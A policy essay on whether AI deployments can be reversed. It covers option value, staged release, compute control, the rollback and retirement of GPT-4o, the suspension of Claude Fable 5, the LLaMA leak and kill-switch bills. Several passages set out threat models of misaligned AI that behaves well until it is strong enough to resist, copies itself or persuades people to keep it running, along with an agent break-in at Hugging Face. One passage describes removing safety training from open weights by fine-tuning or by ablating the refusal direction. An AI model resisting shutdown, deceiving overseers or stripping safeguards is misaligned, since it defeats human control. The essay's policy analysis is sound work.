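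These figures also assume that the developer withdraws the system in time. Suppose the developer can always withdraw it, but some of the damage is done before anyone notices. If that damage is more than 50 of the 80, waiting is the better choice. Detection can be slow. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers nine days before OpenAI's staff realised it. That delay was short enough to limit the damage, but it might be too long with a system that could design a virus.

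A more basic problem is that *r* means the chance of successful withdrawal *if the system is harmful*. Software that does what its makers want is usually easy to switch off, but an AI with goals of its own might copy itself to other computers, or persuade people that they still need it, because it couldn't pursue those goals once shut down. A company might have withdrawn 19 of its last 20 products without trouble and still have only a 20% chance of withdrawing a misaligned one. Deployment looks worth 17.3 using the company's overall record of 95%, but only 6.8 using 20%, which is less than the 8 from waiting.

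Systems of this kind would also undermine learning. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, 20 quiet years lower the chance of a disaster from 20% to 8%, because a harmful technology would probably have shown itself by then. A misaligned AI that behaved well until it was strong enough to resist would also produce 20 quiet years. If all harmful systems were like that, the chance of a disaster would still be 20%. This objection applies to Gans as well, since wider use reveals nothing about a system that is waiting. Neither economic model accounts for developers repeatedly replacing their systems, which means that good behaviour in one system may be weak evidence about the next.

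Slow adoption offers less protection against an AI that escapes control than against the harms Acemoglu and Lensman consider. In their model, damage occurs only in sectors that have adopted the technology. But a sufficiently capable AI could escape from the company that built it before anyone else had adopted it. For that kind of harm, internal deployment may be the irreversible step, and limiting sales would not prevent the escape.

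### Dependence by small steps

A deployment can also become irreversible without any resistance from the AI. A hospital that has used AI to read scans for a month can go back to its radiologists, but after ten years it may have none left, even though no one decided to make the change permanent.

Fisher and Hanemann describe something similar in polluted lakes. If the pollution stops early, trout may recover, though perhaps only after many years. If it stops later, another species may have replaced them, and the trout may not return even when the water is nearly as clean as before. People watching the lake might not know which year was the last in which stopping would have worked.

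Some older technologies have been easier to reverse than others. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, notes that governments forced a switch from leaded to unleaded petrol, and from refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer to ones that didn't, although the replacements cost more at first. Petrol cars have been much harder to replace. Electric cars competed with them at the start of the twentieth century, and people have known for decades that petrol cars pollute more, but drivers began switching in large numbers only recently. The difference seems to be how much else was built around each technology. A refrigerator works much the same with a different gas, whereas petrol cars came with their own factories and filling stations.

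AI that does most kinds of work would be hard to withdraw, like the petrol car. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a scenario in which every AI system does what its user wants. Competition still pushes people to rely on AI a little more each year, because those who don't will fall behind. Eventually, human decisions no longer have much effect on how society runs. No single deployment would look like a mistake, so there might never be an obvious time to withdraw one.

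In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a sector that adopted the technology yesterday is as likely to be stuck with it as one that adopted it 30 years ago. If the chance of being stuck instead rises with use, a developer's ability to withdraw a product in its first month is weak evidence that the developer could withdraw it in its tenth year. Governments would also have a reason to keep some of the old arrangements going, such as training radiologists whom hospitals don't strictly need, so that they could change course later.

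### Ways to keep the choice open

Developers can run a limited pilot instead of releasing a system to everyone or keeping it from everyone. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies should adopt AI, describes this option. A company pays a small cost to learn how the technology works in its own business, and commits only if the results are good.

Staged release applies the same idea to the public. In the first example, suppose only use can reveal the harm and nobody can reverse a deployment. Releasing the system to 10% of users earns a tenth of the benefit and risks a tenth of the damage. If this trial is certain to show whether the system is harmful, it is worth 7.6, compared with 4 for a full release and 0 for waiting. A small trial therefore provides nearly as much value as finding out in a laboratory.

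But the trial is better than a full release only if it has more than about a 71% chance of detecting a harmful system. Under Gans's assumption, a trial with 10% of users would have only a 10% chance, and it would be worth 0.4. The actual chance depends on the kind of harm. Microsoft's small trial in India was enough to show that its chatbot was rude, but a trial of that size couldn't show what happens when every company replaces its junior staff at once. A misaligned AI might also behave well until the trial ended.

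Control over computing power can also make withdrawal more likely to work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) notes that most proposals for slowing AI act on computing power because governments can detect and monitor it. (Li Gan, of Texas A&M University, is not the economist Joshua Gans.) An AI that has copied itself to a thousand places still needs hardware to run on. Vitalik Buterin has proposed chips that stop working without weekly approval, and withholding that approval would in principle stop most of the copies.

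Cutting off an AI system's computing power works best when the system is so large that it can run only in a few known buildings. It works less well when the system is small enough for ordinary servers or its developer has published the weights. Someone also has to be willing to do it. Once hospitals and power grids depend on AI, a shutdown would itself do serious damage, and officials might hesitate until they had proof. Control over chips is therefore most useful early, before much depends on the system, but people are also least likely to think they need it then.

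### When waiting is irreversible too

In the forest example, the cautious choice also keeps options open, but that isn't always so. Fisher and Hanemann considered a government deciding whether to control pollution in a lake. If it controls pollution unnecessarily, it can allow pollution again later, but if it does nothing and the lake passes the point of recovery, it can't go back. Option value therefore favours acting early in this case. The OECD makes a related point about global warming. Spending on prevention may be unrecoverable, but the warming that happens during a delay can't be reversed either.

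Both sides of the AI dispute can appeal to irreversibility. Supporters of a pause can argue that failing to regulate AI, like failing to control pollution, may be hard to reverse, since later laws may not work once powerful systems are everywhere. Accelerationists can argue that delay also causes permanent losses, such as the deaths of people waiting for better medicine. An estimate of the harm from delay already includes those deaths, but a rival's permanent lead is different because it would take away the choice that waiting was meant to preserve.

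Companies that face uncertainty normally have good reason to put off investments they can't reverse. Tan argues that this doesn't hold in a race to AGI, because a player that waits may lose its independence to a successful rival or be harmed by that rival's failure. In the first example, suppose waiting brings a 10% chance that a rival gains a permanent lead, which would mean a loss of 50. The value of waiting falls from 8 to 3, which is less than the 4 from deploying irreversibly. If the lead would last only a few months and the loss were 10, waiting would still be worth 7. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on whether a lead in AI would last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would, but people who expect rapid recursive self-improvement think a few months could be decisive.

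Gan treats the danger from a rival as a deadline and asks what a developer could achieve before then. The paper's scenario, based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, starts with AI that fully automates software engineering. At full speed, AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything arrives 18 months later, and there is a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so the leader can add 12 months of delay, for a total of 30 months.

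Safety research would have to make the final model about 57 times safer to keep the danger under a ceiling of roughly 1% a month. At the assumed rate of progress, that would take at least 17 months, even with all of the company's computing power devoted to safety. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it were half as productive as assumed, that minimum would rise to 34 months and no policy could satisfy both the ceiling and the deadline.

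If safety research is productive enough, customers could lose surprisingly little from the delay. Under Gan's plan, the developer works only on safety at first, then does the development it had put off. Computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, so a developer that starts a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use many of the rest for more safety work. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to meet both limits, the chance of losing control falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose about 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

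The plan works only if what researchers learn from today's models still protects people from later ones. Models already in use can also cause harm during a pause in training. A developer that stopped training but did no safety research would use up part of its 12 months without making the next model any safer.

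## Models that were withdrawn and models that could not be

Launching first and correcting mistakes later makes sense only if the correction works. Developers and governments have tried to undo several deployments since 2023, with very different results.

| Attempt | How long it took | Who resisted | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update to GPT-4o, April 2025 | 5 days from the start of the rollout | Hardly anyone | The version from the week before |
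| Removal of GPT-4o, August 2025 | Immediate, but undone within days | Paying users | The model itself, for subscribers |
| Retirement of GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days' notice, six months after the first attempt | A small group of users | Access for programmers |
| Suspension of Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Same day | Anthropic, which objected but obeyed | Older Claude models, then Fable 5 again after 19 days |
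| Leak of Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | Never undone | Nobody needed to | Every copy |

### The flattering update

OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored the model over the weekend, and by Sunday they knew something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they didn't want to destabilise the service.

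OpenAI could do this because it ran every copy of the model, and it didn't need to understand the fault first. It later explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured flattery.

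Users in the trial had liked the new version, but a few days wasn't long enough for many people to depend on it. Restoring the old version couldn't take back the answers people had already received. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, when many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so if one in a million acted on bad advice, that would be 500 people.

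### Why GPT-4o came back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored the older model for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI (2026) later said some of these subscribers had wanted more time to move creative work to the new model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Some had grown attached to it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

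The technical step was much the same as in April, since OpenAI only had to change which model its computers ran. The social effect was quite different, because in August OpenAI took away what people had been using for 15 months, whereas in April it had withdrawn something they had used for a few days and restored what they were used to.

The protest doesn't prove that OpenAI couldn't have removed a dangerous model. OpenAI was replacing an old product, and a company can give way to its customers over that without much risk. Many of them might have accepted the loss if OpenAI had said the model was harming people, but those who relied on it most for emotional support might have been the least willing to believe the warning. The protest also arose without any known effort by GPT-4o to stay in service. A more capable system that tried to stay in service could presumably win far more support.

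OpenAI tried again to withdraw GPT-4o on 29 January 2026, announcing that it would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. By then OpenAI had given GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more of the personality that users had missed, and it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on any given day. That figure understates users' attachment, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. That 0.1% could also easily be several hundred thousand people.

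Some of them started building their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. They had an obvious way to do it, since programmers could still use the model after it left ChatGPT, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms. According to the same page, GPT-5.1, one of the warmer replacements, left ChatGPT on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o. If OpenAI keeps replacing models that quickly, users may have less time to get attached to any of them.

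The second attempt worked because OpenAI had spent six months preparing a substitute and most users had already moved to it. A company that has just discovered a dangerous fault can't wait that long.

### A recall by government order

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 was the first time government intervention had ended general access to a model, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The export-control order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and the company complied the same day, though it called the order a misunderstanding. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so wide distribution alone doesn't make a model hard to withdraw.

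Customers lost their tools. The law firm Steptoe observed that any team that had standardised on one model had just seen how it could disappear indefinitely without warning, and advised firms not to let anything critical depend on a single tool. The damage was limited because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, still worked. An order that switched off all of a company's models after banks had relied on them for years would be far more disruptive, and officials would be more reluctant to give it.

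The government obtained changes to Fable 5, but not its permanent withdrawal. The model returned on 1 July with a new filter, and Opus 4.8 answers any request the filter blocks. Within days, some users complained that the model was refusing basic biology questions and restricting more of their coding work.

The dispute also exposed the lack of any agreed test for when a bypass of a model's safeguards justifies a recall. Anthropic proposed scoring each bypass on four criteria:

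1. How much ability it gives someone beyond what existing tools offer.
2. How many kinds of attack it helps with.
3. How little effort it takes to turn into a real attack.
4. How easily other people could find it.

By Anthropic's account, the technique that prompted the order would score very low on the first, since weaker models could do the same things. A shared scale would make it easier for outsiders to judge whether a recall was reasonable. But Anthropic was drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all sell AI models and have an interest in keeping recalls rare. The scale also covers only misuse by people, so it would be little help in deciding whether to withdraw a model that was pursuing its own goals.

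### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, in February 2023 and offered the weights only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a link to all the weights on the message board 4chan.

Meta got some websites to take down copies of the weights, but people were also sharing them directly from one computer to another, with no company in between that could stop them. Within days, programmers had the smallest model running on ordinary laptops. Stanford researchers spent less than $600 turning it into an assistant called Alpaca, then took their public demonstration offline about a week after launch, partly because Alpaca made things up. By then they had published their training data and method, which other people used to build similar assistants.

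A set of weights is a large file. Anyone who has it can run the model offline without the developer knowing, and can give someone else a perfect copy. If 10,000 people had downloaded LLaMA and Meta had persuaded 99% of them to delete it, 100 people would still have had it, and any one of them could have supplied everyone else again.

The largest models are harder to run, even for someone who has a copy. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 1,000 gigabytes, so holding them takes at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few people have that hardware at home, and a cloud company could refuse to rent it to them for this purpose. But a government or a large criminal group can afford it, and researchers keep finding ways to get similar ability from smaller models.

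The LLaMA leak caused no known disaster, which shows that a release can be permanent without being especially harmful. But LLaMA is very weak by current standards, so the leak is not evidence that leaking or publishing a much stronger model would be equally harmless.

In July 2023, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially. Many other developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI, have since deliberately published their models' weights. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

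### How users remove safeguards

Developers protect a model partly with separate filters that read requests and answers. Someone running a downloaded model can simply leave the filters out.

The other main protection is training the model to refuse dangerous requests. This training changes the weights, so a copy of the model includes it, but a user can undo much of it by training the model further. In 2023, Pranav Gade and three colleagues spent less than $200 to undo most of the safety training in a version of Llama 2, and the model kept its general abilities. Undoing the training costs much less than building the model because the model already contains the knowledge, and the user only has to stop it from refusing.

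Users may not even need to retrain a model to stop it from refusing requests. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found that refusal depended largely on a single pattern in each model's internal activity. Editing the weights to erase that pattern stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests and did little damage to their other abilities.

Developers can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, which is harder to reverse. But a general model may be able to work out some of what it was never taught, and a user can supply the missing material.

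Fable 5 differs from the restricted Mythos 5 only in its safeguards. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights could discard the filters and probably train away many of the refusals. The result would be close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers too dangerous to sell to the public.

### The case for publishing weights

The arrival of Kimi K3 prompted American companies to defend open weights in July 2026, amid talk in Washington of restricting them. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, compares open models to open-source software, which supports most of the internet and many US military and federal systems. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that 235 companies had signed the letter by 2 August.

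On safety, the signatories argue that closed models can also be breached or misused, and can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. If everyone depends on a few closed models, each is a single point of failure. With open weights, many independent researchers can study a model, find its faults and develop safeguards.

The suspension of Fable 5 adds to this case. A hospital that ran a downloaded model on its own computers could have kept using it whatever the developer or the government decided, because the developer could not have recalled it. For people outside the United States, who might lose access because of an American security concern, this reliability is a strong reason to prefer open models.

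The comparison with open-source software is weaker for repairs. A flaw in ordinary software usually endangers the person running it, who therefore wants the corrected version. An open model that will help people make weapons endangers everyone else, and someone who wants that help has no reason to install a safer version. Independent researchers may find the fault and publish a fix without removing the danger.

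Anthropic didn't sign, and critics accused it of wanting to protect its closed models from competition. Three days later, Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. It asked instead for keeping powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The letter's signatories defend distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, as a widely used and legitimate technique.

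Anthropic's main worry about openness was biological weapons. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years even if everything went well. If that is right, giving attackers and defenders the same model helps the attackers more. Anthropic said developers should settle such questions by testing models before release rather than assuming the answer.

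Applying the same tests to open and closed models might still amount to a ban on some open ones. A closed model could pass because its filters stop dangerous answers. A fair test of an open model would have to assume that users will remove its safeguards, so open models above a certain level of ability might always fail. This difference in treatment would follow from a real difference in risk, because a developer can correct a closed model that passed by mistake, but supporters of open weights would still see it as a ban.

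### Powers to reverse a release

California's legislature passed an early version of such a law in 2024. The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to build "full shutdown" capabilities into their models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). That duty covered only copies under the developer's control, partly because developers of open models had objected that they couldn't shut down copies held by others. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

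In June 2026, Amodei proposed that outside experts test the most powerful models, as regulators test aeroplanes, and that the government have the power to get a release "blocked or reversed" if a model isn't safe enough. The power would cover only four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, a concern that soon arose in practice with the Fable 5 order.

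The comparison with aeroplanes fits closed models well. Regulators can ground an aircraft model because they know who owns each aircraft, and a closed AI model is even easier to withdraw because its developer can switch off every copy. But nobody keeps a register of who has downloaded an open model's weights, so the power to block a release is the only part of Amodei's proposal that could have much effect on open models.

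Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill would require large developers to maintain the ability to stop a model running, cut off users and shut the model down completely. Developers would have 15 days to report a serious incident. The Department of Homeland Security could then order anything from a suspension of some accounts to a full shutdown.

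Companies would get a clearer process than Anthropic got in June. They could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime, and could later go to court. The department would have to explain each order to Congress.

Companies that broke the rules could face penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The bill applies to companies earning at least $500 million a year from the technology, or about $1.4 million a day. The higher penalty would be ruinous for the smallest companies, but only about 15% of daily revenue for one earning $50 billion a year. Such a company might pay for a few days to keep a valuable model running, though the government could also ask a court to intervene.

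Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the bill, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). This is the economists' point about option value, since a developer that can reliably withdraw a model has less reason to delay releasing it. The argument depends on the shutdown working, but the bill provides for an audit after a shutdown order and doesn't specifically require companies to rehearse a shutdown beforehand.

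### Incidents the bill might miss

Lieu and Moran said their bill addressed the problems behind both the Hugging Face break-in and the suspension of Fable 5. It isn't clear that the bill's wording covers either one.

The department could order a shutdown only after a "covered incident", which excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) pointed out that the Hugging Face break-in began in a test and mainly involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment stopped being controlled when the agents got out, but a court might not agree.

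Researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards before anyone was known to have been harmed. The bill's covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, interference with a shutdown, hiding from monitors, and loss of control. A customer tricking a model into writing attack code doesn't obviously fit any of these. The revenue rule is also a problem, because it counts earnings from the technology in the previous calendar year. If that means a particular model, Fable 5 had none because it was three days old. The department could fix this, since the bill lets it change by rule which companies and systems are covered, but only Congress could change what counts as a covered incident.

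The bill was still in committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before the new Congress met in January. In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, had also planned a bill requiring a shutdown mechanism. According to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026), senators from both parties expected no action soon. One of them, Mark Warner, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

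Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) noted in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency power to halt a model, and that this power would take effect almost immediately, long before most of the act's other measures. That timing makes sense if an emergency might come before the new regulator is ready, but officials could have to decide on a shutdown before they had evaluators who could tell them whether it was necessary.

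### Beyond the reach of a shutdown order

Lieu accepts that the Kill Switch Act, as written, would not affect open-weight models. "People just take them and they can change whatever it is they want," he said of released models, in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The wording might still cover a large American company that sold access to an open model running on its own computers, but it couldn't cover a private copy or a copy in China.

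Shutting down a closed model doesn't erase what people learned from it either. Someone who used the model to find a flaw in a bank's software still knows about the flaw. A rival that trained its own model on the first one's answers keeps whatever abilities its model gained. Even people who only hear that a developer has succeeded learn that the goal is achievable, and they may spend more to reach it.

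Dependence is the one problem of this kind that a law could reduce in advance. The Kill Switch Act would direct Homeland Security to consider moving operations to a backup or an earlier model, and to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. But a backup helps only if somebody has kept it working. Although the bill requires developers to be able to switch off their models, it doesn't require the hospitals and power companies that use those models to be able to operate without them.
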